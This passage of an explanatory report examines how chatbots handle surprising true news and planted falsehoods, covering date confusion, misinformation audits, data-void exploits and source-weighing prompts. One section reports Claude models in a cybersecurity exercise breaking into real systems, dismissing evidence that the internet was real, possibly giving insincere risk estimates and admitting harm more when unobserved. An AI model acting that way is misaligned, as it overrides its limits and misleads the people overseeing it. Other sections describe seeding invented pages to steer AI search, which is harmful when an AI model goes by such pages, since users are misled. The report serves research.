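A model can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true report because it doesn't fit the world as it stood at the training cutoff. On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a military raid. That morning, the magazine *Wired* asked four chatbots why it had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* gives two of the replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or social media had confused the user. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise.

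Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's Gemini did not make this mistake. *Wired*'s article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* describes how Claude first replied that neither event had happened as of its January 2025 cutoff. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly.

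### Was the training cutoff to blame?

*Wired* called the wrong answers expected behaviour, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the real fault was that ChatGPT decides inconsistently when to search. Searches cost money and slow down replies, so chatbots run them only for questions that seem to need them.

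The Tow Center's evidence is a single repetition, and by 5 January there was far more coverage to find. But it shows that a model with an old cutoff can still answer correctly. Perplexity's explanation also supports the Tow Center. A spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that it devoted fewer resources to answering.

The missing search explains why ChatGPT didn't have the news, but not why it denied the event instead of saying it didn't know. A model would have no memory of an event after its training cutoff whether or not the event happened, so not remembering Maduro's capture has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence against it.

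The question was some evidence that the capture had happened. Suppose a model assigns a 0.5% chance to the United States capturing Maduro at some point after its cutoff, and people are 50 times more likely to ask why it happened if it did than if it didn't. The question alone should then raise the probability to 20%, which is far too high for the model to deny the event. It is still too low to confirm it, so the model has good reason to search. If the search returns reports that are together 1,000 times more likely if the capture happened than if it didn't, the probability rises to 99.6%.

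### How often do models admit that they don't know?

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" when they didn't know. They estimated each model's cutoff from the date when its accuracy dropped, then counted how often it declined to answer questions about later events. They also asked each model to state its own cutoff.

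| Model | Declined to answer after the estimated cutoff (%) | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | January 2025 | July 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95 | January 2025 | April 2024 |
| Grok 4 | 77 | November 2024 | late 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | August 2024 | November 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32 | July 2024 | September 2021 |
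| Gemma 3 4B | 13 | August 2024 | November 2023 |

Declining to answer is different from denying an event, and it is usually the right response for a model that cannot search. Gemma 3 4B rarely declined, but its answers about later events averaged only 0.14 out of 2. The questions didn't test whether a model would accept a report of a new event, so a model that declined 99% of them might still tell a user that a true report was false.

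Six of these seven models gave a cutoff that was between six months and almost three years too early. A model that places its cutoff in 2023 may treat even a report from 2024 as unlikely.

### When a model sees the evidence and rejects it

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When he told the model that it was 2025, it rejected the date, according to his account quoted in the blog post *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Karpathy showed it articles, images and Wikipedia entries from 2025, but it called them AI-generated and listed details in them as supposed proof.

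Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. It told him it was suffering from "temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article.

The model had one good reason to trust the search results more than Karpathy's articles: Google's results are harder for a user to forge than text he pastes into a chat. Suppose the model gave a 2% chance that the year was 2025, and a 50% chance that Karpathy was a forger who would produce such articles in any year. As with the suspect photograph of the museum ticket, the likelihood ratio could never exceed 2, so the probability that the year was 2025 could not rise above about 4%, however many articles he pasted.

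But discounting the user's evidence would have done little harm if the model had started with a sensible estimate of the date. If it had given 2025, the correct year, a 90% probability, that probability would have stayed at 90% or higher, even if the model had discounted Karpathy's evidence just as heavily.

A high starting probability is reasonable because people only use a model after its cutoff. A model that assumes its cutoff is the current date will always be wrong about the date. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, four months after its stated cutoff. If people use such a model for a year, they ask their questions 4 to 16 months after the cutoff, or 10 months on average.

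### When a model accepts the evidence only as fiction

Gemini 3 also sometimes used new information without accepting that it was true. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* describes what happened when Alice Blair asked the model to edit an issue of her newsletter about recent events in AI. The model's instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the reasoning summary that Google shows users, the model treated this date as the future, doubted that GPT-5 existed and concluded that the newsletter must be fiction. It then returned ordinary editing suggestions that showed no sign of these doubts.

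In its reasoning, the model mentioned only flow, clarity and internal consistency. An editor who thinks a newsletter is fiction has little reason to check whether its claims are true, so someone who read only the model's suggestions would have thought it had accepted the facts.

Another user reported that Gemini 3 often doubted the date during programming work and sometimes doubted the results of web searches. Turning on search ended the disbelief for Karpathy, but it therefore doesn't always do so. These reports from individual users don't show how common the problem was. The summaries may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answers.

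### Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

The most detailed measurements of this disbelief come from an accident during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into the computers of fictional companies. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and the models broke into real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of how the models had interpreted the evidence. Two of them, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, had mostly described the real internet as simulated.

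At one point, Claude Mythos 5 noted signs that it was on the real internet but dismissed them, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. This was poor evidence of a simulation, because a simulation running in 2026 would normally show the same date as the real internet. The date suggests a simulation only if the model already assumes that 2026 hasn't arrived.

Anthropic then showed separate copies of each model the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the rest of the task. The copies of Claude Mythos 5 judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the task, the model had clearly said the evidence was real in only 1% of its steps. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and hadn't considered the question in 27%. For the research model, Anthropic examined only the period when the model was trying to work out whether the internet was real. Its copies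 judged that 66% of the evidence came from the real internet, while the model had judged that 31% did.

Bias doesn't explain all of this difference. The original models had been told they were in a simulation, which was a good reason to expect one, but the copies saw the evidence without that information. The copies also had to answer a direct question, while the originals raised the subject only when it occurred to them.

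However, Claude Mythos 5 also treated signs of a real internet as further evidence that it was in a simulation. When outside companies' security scanners installed a software package the model had published, it took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. Someone who already expects a simulation may reasonably interpret the scanners this way, but treating them as new evidence for a simulation would count the original expectation twice.

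The model's statements also became less accurate as evidence accumulated. Anthropic paused the record of the task at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers soon after it settled on its plan, about 15% by its 250th action, and close to zero later. The share jumped back to about 40% after the software condensed the record a second time to save space, which suggests that the model's own earlier text was helping to sustain its disbelief.

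### Was their disbelief reasonable?

In July, Anthropic called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable, because the prompt had told them so and such exercises often include realistic details. In September, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

The research model's reasoning shows how an explanation can fit almost any evidence. The model tested whether the internet it was using was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. A perfect replica would produce the same results as the real internet, so no test could tell them apart. The only argument against a replica is that it was very improbable before the tests.

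Suppose that, given the prompt, the probability of an ordinary simulation is 98.9%, that of the real internet is 1% and that of a perfect replica is 0.1%. If the tests rule out an ordinary simulation, the real internet is still ten times as probable as the replica, so its probability rises to 91%. The research model eventually stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. But when Anthropic reran the earlier period of testing, the model again concluded in 75% of the reruns that the internet was simulated.

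Some of the denials may not have been sincere. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it gave 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%, despite having no new evidence. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, instead of 13%, when told that nobody operating the system would read its reply. Measurements of the model's internal states weakly supported the same interpretation. Anthropic now says that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, given that they were based on what the models said.

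Newer models may do better. Anthropic gave several models the records of these two incidents and asked whether the systems in them were real. Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged they were real in about 65% of its answers for one incident and 79% for the other, while Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at most 22%. But Claude Mythos 5.1 was judging another model's actions, and it might be less objective about its own after hours of work.

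### Where does the disbelief come from?

The best-supported explanation is that models treat their training cutoff as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that, after training as assistants, models behaved as if the current year were within one year of their training cutoff. The year a model states when asked comes from this later training and depends partly on the years in the training examples. The explanation fits the case of Claude Mythos 5 and the clocks, as well as an April 2025 report on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. There, the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. When the user asked what day it was, it apologised for its mistake but still described April 2025 as about a year away.

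A wrong date alone doesn't explain why a model would suspect an elaborate deception. Blair suggests that Google trained Gemini 3 too heavily on evaluations, so it came to expect them everywhere. She reports that, when asked during a casual programming task, the model estimated a 10% to 65% chance that it was being evaluated. Her explanation is a conjecture based on the model's behaviour, not on knowledge of how Google trained it.

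Anthropic proposes a similar explanation for its own models, which may assume a simulation whenever they are unsure because many of their training tasks use simulated websites. In some of these tasks, Claude Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that the website was simulated. But the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late, so the training didn't seem to reward this excuse. The models could still have learned to expect simulations just from seeing so many, and Anthropic says it has not found a definite cause.

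Training against manipulation could also make models more suspicious. Attackers often try to make a model accept strange claims about its situation, and a model that learns to resist them might become sceptical of all strange claims, including true ones. This is a guess. The closest evidence is Perplexity's statement that its system treated a question about a real event as likely fraud, but that statement was about how the system handled the question, not how a model was trained.

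### What do the date and a search achieve?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, instructions placed before the conversation got models to state the intended year up to 94.6% of the time, across 351 different years. Karpathy thought his version of Gemini 3 might have had outdated instructions, which would help explain why it got the year wrong.

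Developers can also remove the date by accident. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined six templates, the formats that turn a conversation into the text a model receives. All six insert a date, and five take it from the computer's clock. But in the Granite and Mistral templates, the date is part of the default instructions and disappears if developers write their own.

A model that has the correct date can still reject true reports from that year. Gemini 3 had the date when it treated Blair's newsletter as fiction, as did the models Zhang and Stadie tested, which flagged 20% to 68% of genuine news passages as fabricated. A prompt that also gives the training cutoff might help more, because the model could then infer how much news its training data lacks. Some of the templates include both dates.

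Searching before answering gives the model the information it lacks. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their cutoffs, such as drug approvals and sports results. Without a search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. The experiment also recorded how often models searched but opened none of the pages they found, since a model can miss the evidence even after a successful search.

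So far, few controlled studies have measured how often models from 2026 deny real events. A useful test would show models true and invented reports of equally surprising events, with and without the date and a search tool, and count how often they reject true reports and accept invented ones.

A model should stop disbelieving a reported event when the evidence would be very improbable if the event had not happened, and when that evidence comes from sources that a suspected deceiver doesn't control. Ten articles pasted by one user may all be forgeries, but it would be much harder to plant the same story with ten established news organisations. It would be safer for developers to have a model look for independent reports of a surprising claim than to tell it to believe whatever its searches return, because believing every result would make planted articles more effective. On the morning of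 Maduro's capture, Claude found ten news sources, whereas a search for the invented Disney fine would have found only the attacker's article.

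## How do public chatbots handle falsehoods on the live web?

To find out how often chatbots make mistakes like ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture, auditors put the same questions to several products and check the answers. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to test chatbots on false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. In one of these stories, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026.

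The auditors chose 15 stories that had appeared since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had, for example by asking why Ukraine bombed the monastery. In mid-July, they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. They also entered the questions into four search engines, three of which often show an AI-written summary above their results.

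An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, assessed it accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. Overall, the AI summaries debunked most stories too, but less often. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so these results don't all cover the same stories.

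NPR compared AI answers with ordinary search results by counting only the worst failures. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots did better than the search engines, and the AI summaries did worse. Both standards were lenient, because one late caveat or one good link was enough to pass.

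Every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that denied every surprising event would have got a perfect score. But some answers showed better judgement than blanket denial. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited data.

### Before and after a fact-check

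Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in August 2026. Starting in February, it asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 about each claim just before publishing its own article on the claim, and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Most of the models said an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window was real, and Grok and ChatGPT mistook a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv.

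Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 were about pictures or videos. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images, so a model may have judged a picture it could not see. OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had used developer channels instead of the consumer products. Google said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot consistently debunked them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the chatbot could already find the published fact-checks.

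Timing may explain much of the difference between the two audits. The stories in the NPR test were up to seven months old, and NewsGuard had already investigated them. Full Fact often asked its first questions when there was little reliable coverage to find. After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself. Grok used one of the articles to correct its claim that a fake picture of burning ambulances was real.

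Chatbots still made other mistakes after the fact-check. Two Gemini models continued to say that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor of New York. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated both before and after the fact-check appeared. Full Fact did not compare these claims with similar ones that had not been fact-checked, so other news coverage may explain some of the corrections.

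### Invented topics with no competing pages

Researchers who test chatbots on real falsehoods cannot control what else is on the web. They can avoid this problem by inventing a topic and publishing the only pages about it. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues did this in April 2026 on nine sites where ordinary users can post, including Medium and YouTube. They then questioned ten AI search products every day for a week.

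One topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a supposed way to reduce bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks. Eight of the ten products cited the articles about it. Only three cited the articles about an invented split keyboard. Three products cited the articles on the third topic, a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the researchers added an invented statistic. Southern (2026) points out in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that all four English-language products cited the articles about the protocol, but none cited those about the keyboard and only Perplexity cited those about programmers.

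The table shows how often seven of the products cited the articles about the protocol, counting from the day each product first cited one. It also shows how often they repeated distinctive details from the articles, such as an invented institute or percentage. The eighth product, Yuanbao, gave only five answers in this period.

| Product | Cited the articles (%) | Repeated invented details (%) |
|---|---|---|
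| Grok | 94 | 53 |
| Doubao | 86 | 66 |
| Kimi | 65 | 50 |
| Wenxin | 64 | 48 |
| Google AI | 45 | 6 |
| Perplexity | 37 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 35 | 10 |

Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the answers endorsed the claims, so some answers may have cited an article to question it. Perplexity often cited the articles but never repeated their details.

A repeat of the test used ten more invented topics, with three posts about each. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one product's answers. Eight products cited a photography project, seven a snack shop, five a late-night soymilk stall and three a smart door latch. None cited an aroma storage box. Like the keyboard, the box had no competing pages, so a lack of competition was not enough to get an invented topic into the answers.

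The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In each of five comparisons, a single article on a site that AI search products often cite appeared in answers before a matching article on a site they rarely cite. Rarely cited sites needed at least 20 posts to get a result, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced none within a week. The products therefore favour some sources, but many of those sources let almost anyone publish. Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 90 minutes of the payment, the firm had published 13 posts, and Doubao had cited one and repeated its details.

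*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) studied *data voids*, topics on which the web has little or no reliable material. The researchers published one page on each of 56 such topics and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page appeared in 31% of responses, and in 42% when it was on an established site or on a new site that they had submitted to search engines. Only 27% of the responses that cited or used the page included a warning. Sceptical wording in the question made little difference.

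### When should a lack of other sources raise suspicion?

A chatbot may be justified in citing the only page about a soymilk stall, because most small food stalls get little coverage. Suppose that 90% of such pages describe a real stall, that a real stall has a 70% chance of having no other coverage, and that an invented stall never has any. Finding no other coverage then lowers the probability that the stall is real only from 90% to 86%. A real eye disease, by contrast, would almost certainly appear in medical references. If a real disease has a 1% chance of having no other coverage, and the other assumptions stay the same, finding none lowers the probability that the disease is real from 90% to 8%.

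Chatbots failed this easier test with bixonimania, an eye disease that Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team made up. According to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, they posted their invented findings in 2024 and listed the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad as funders. Smithsonian Magazine reports that ChatGPT might then suggest bixonimania to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids.

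A shortage of good sources explains this case less well than the others. In the data-void tests, the user asked about the invented topic by name, so the chatbot had few other pages to find. But there is plenty of reliable medical writing for a chatbot to use when a user describes sore eyes. The disease may have been in ChatGPT's training data or turned up in a search, but either way ChatGPT could have detected that the funders came from fantasy and science fiction.

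### True news and slightly false questions

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can find and accept true reports. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they had a language model write 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on each of six regional BBC services. They put the resulting 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search.

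They also altered some of the US and Canadian questions to include a false detail. One question attributed a figure on the progress of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, to the Heritage Foundation, though the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. The correct choice was an added option for insufficient information to answer. The table shows the share of ordinary questions each chatbot answered correctly, followed by its results on 100 altered questions.

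| Chatbot | Ordinary questions correct (%) | False details noticed (%) | Altered questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 80 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | – | – |

The multiple-choice format made the ordinary questions easier. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

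Most of the mistakes on ordinary questions came from what the chatbots found or failed to find. In 39% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 33%, it found a page on the right subject that gave different details. It overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or beliefs in only 8% of the errors, or about 1% of all answers. These shares are approximate, because three language models classified the errors and all agreed on just over half, but the chatbots rarely rejected a true report that they had found.

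A page with different details is not always a worse source. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an account of the audit from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of a question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. BBC Hindi gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. The audit marked this wrong because it used the BBC's figure as the correct answer, without checking which source was better.

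Such substitutions were especially common in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other regions. When answering questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. All the searches came from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the altered questions correctly. Similarly, models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment questioned an impossible statistic but still relied on the analyst.

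These results look much worse than those of the NPR test, in which half of the questions also contained a false assumption. But NPR asked about whole stories that governments had spread and fact-checkers had investigated. Suzgun and colleagues changed a single detail, which created a new error that nobody had published a correction for. The chatbots also differed, since NPR ran its test five months later.

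### Did Russian sites infect the chatbots?

In 2025, NewsGuard claimed that the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites, had caused chatbots to repeat Russian falsehoods. Lawfare similarly argued that what AI systems absorb and repeat from propaganda outlets is a greater threat than what they create. On this view, a government can influence chatbots by flooding the web with articles.

Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. As Guerra and colleagues summarise their reply, chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sites because of data voids, meaning a lack of reliable pages on a topic, and not because the network had flooded the web. If the number of articles is the problem, developers should block the network. If data voids are the problem, another network could fill them after the first is blocked, so someone needs to publish a good account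 of the disputed claim.

Later tests mostly support the shortage explanation. Guerra and colleagues needed only one page per topic. Liu and colleagues found that topics with 20 articles got about five times as many citations as a topic with one, although they tested each number of articles on a different topic. Full Fact's before-and-after comparison suggests that a good page that fills the gap can correct an answer. NPR found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results included them, so the chatbots did not seem unusually likely to use these sites.

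When NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and more often in Mandarin. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the sources available in each language, since state-sponsored content heavily influences Mandarin-language sites.

The two explanations also overlap. Every new false story begins in a data void, because nobody has had time to rebut it, and a network that publishes thousands of stories can be the first to fill many such gaps. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that inaccurate answers were more common when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, so both conditions may matter.

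The number of articles could also affect chatbots' answers through training. The tests with invented topics lasted days or weeks, so they mainly measured what chatbots found by searching. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. False articles in the training data might make answers worse, and a test of search results would miss this.

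### Why do audits disagree?

The choice of false claims can change an audit's result even when the method stays the same. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), a monthly audit of 11 chatbots, the failure rate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. The edition published in September (NewsGuard, 2025) gave an average of 35% for ten chatbots. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January. The January audit used ten false claims, so replacing one that fooled no chatbots with one that fooled them all would have raised the rate by 10 points. Changes of this size don't necessarily mean the chatbots got better or worse.

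Auditors also disagree about what counts as a failure. In July 2025, the chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time and gave no answer 5% of the time, and NewsGuard counted both as failures. By September, they answered every question. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that becoming less cautious made the chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news. Web search improved some answers, but the chatbots also used unreliable sites and sometimes confused established newspapers with Russian imitations.

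Chatbots' measured failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The company Forum AI studied four chatbots and found a factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). When the study also counted bias and poor choice of sources, the failure rate was 90%. NPR checked only the central claims in each answer, so an answer with a minor error could still count as a debunk.

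The wording and selection of questions also affect the results. Google told NPR that the questions in its test were rare and unrepresentative of normal use, which is probably true of most questions about state propaganda. An audit of such questions can show how chatbots handle difficult cases, but not how often an ordinary user reads something false.

### How much of the result is due to the model?

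An audit of a public chatbot tests the model, the search engine and the developer's instructions together. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. Its high score in the main test is therefore a poor measure of how well the model judges evidence.

Access to publishers also differs between products. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened legal action against AI companies that ignore the restrictions, so a developer that complies gives its model fewer good pages to use.

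Citations don't fully reveal which evidence influenced an answer. In research at Washington University in St. Louis, described by NPR, the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, but the stories with the most state-aligned coverage may also have been the hardest to debunk.

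To separate the model's effect from that of its search engine, auditors would have to give several models the same pages, as researchers do in laboratory tests of planted documents. They would also need to include true stories as surprising as the false ones.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks chatbots to take a second look at the evidence and sources after their first answer, and usually gets a better response. The second request may prompt a new search. It may also get the model to use an ability to judge sources that it already had but did not apply the first time.

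## Can instructions make a model discount weak evidence without doubting everything?

Caulfield habitually asks chatbots to look again at their evidence, and developers could easily put the same request in a model's standing instructions. Such an instruction works only if it makes the model rely less on weak evidence without also relying less on good evidence.

### Warnings about bad statistics

Pradhan and Goley tested three instructions on the workplace chats in which one analyst contradicts three other sources. A general warning told the models to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically. A statistical warning told them to check that each source's statistics were consistent and flag any that weren't. A checklist named the exact checks that would expose the flaws, including the width of a confidence interval and the limits on correlations and p-values. A developer would have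 to know the flaws in advance to write that checklist, so its results show roughly the best that a warning of this kind could do.

The general warning had no consistent effect. When the analyst's statistics were valid, five of the six models gave her more weight after the warning. When her statistics were impossible, three models gave her more weight and three gave her slightly less. The table shows how the other two instructions changed her influence, measured by the Source Preference Index (0 if the model ignores her, 1 if it adopts her figure).

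| Model | Valid: no instruction | Valid: warning | Valid: checklist | Impossible: no instruction | Impossible: warning | Impossible: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
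| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a clear example of the problem. The statistical warning reduced the analyst's influence by 0.15 when her statistics were impossible and by 0.17 when they were valid, which is blanket scepticism. The checklist reduced it by 0.45 and 0.30, respectively. In one trial, the analyst said that 49% of customers stay, while the others averaged 82.3%. At these average index values, the checklist would raise Sonnet's estimate in that trial from 61% to 76% when her statistics were impossible, and from 58% to 68% when they were valid.

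The checklist widened the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. Without any instruction, valid statistics gave the analyst only 0.04 more influence than impossible ones, on average. The difference was about 0.09 with the statistical warning and 0.18 with the checklist. Pradhan and Goley conclude that none of the instructions produced selective judgement. That is fair if good evidence must lose no influence, but it understates the checklist's effect.

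In two cases, an instruction came close to making a model discount only the weak evidence. The checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 by 0.22 and that of valid ones by only 0.04. The statistical warning had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.5, with reductions of 0.24 and 0.05.

The checklist had quite a different effect on Qwen3 32B and OLMo, which trusted the analyst more in both cases. Qwen3 32B doubled the influence of her valid statistics. This may be because a list of statistical checks also leads a model to treat statistics as important, and the analyst was the only source who offered any.

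It is also unclear how much influence the analyst deserved, because the experiment has no correct answer. A plain average of all four sources would give her an index of 0.25. With the checklist, Sonnet gave her more than that when her statistics were valid and less when they were impossible, which may well be better judgement than its original 0.72 and 0.64.

### Rating the source before updating

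Ashkinaze and colleagues had more success with instructions that set out steps for the model to follow. They compared their basic prompt, which only reports a news site's figure and asks again, with four longer ones:

- Asking the model to think step by step improved truth discernment, so updates depended more on whether the claim would bring the model closer to the truth.
- Asking whether its original answer was correct, and telling it to keep that answer if so, made it keep more correct answers.
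- Asking it to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then update significantly, moderately or minimally, improved source discernment.
- Presenting the task as a Bayesian update, with the same advice about reliable and unreliable sites, also improved source discernment but made truth discernment worse.

Telling a model to follow a Bayesian procedure evidently doesn't make it carry one out. The Bayesian prompt made models pay more attention to the source, but it also made them easier to mislead. They updated more in general, so they abandoned more of their correct answers.

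Having the models rate the site raised their source discernment only slightly, from about 0.03 to 0.089 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gain was small partly because the models' ratings agreed only moderately with the published ones, and telling a model to use its rating doesn't make the rating more accurate.

These measures also don't show how the instructions affected the model's use of good evidence. Source discernment is a rank correlation, so it would rise even if a model updated less for every site, as long as it cut its updates most for the bad ones. A model could also keep more of its correct answers just by changing its answers less often. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to deployed retrieval systems, which seems reasonable because they are easy to add. Developers who do so should check how many true corrections the model still accepts.

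### Restating the track records and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues report the largest gains in following a source's record. In their fictional cases, two observers with different records disagree. They added text to all 500 cases just before the final question and tested three Qwen models with reasoning mode off. The table shows the swap effect, which is 0 if a model ignores the records and 100 if it always follows them.

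| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts plus a rule for weighing them | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The restated facts were already in the case, but repeating them close to the question made the two larger models use the track records more. Organising the facts by source instead of writing them as prose made little further difference to the swap effect.

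The rule added 39 points in one of these models and 47 in the other. It told the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether reports come from independent evidence and when the events happened. It also said that repeated reports of the same evidence don't count as independent corroboration, and that the answer shouldn't depend on the order of the text alone. It didn't favour either answer or say how much weight a record of seven out of eight deserves.

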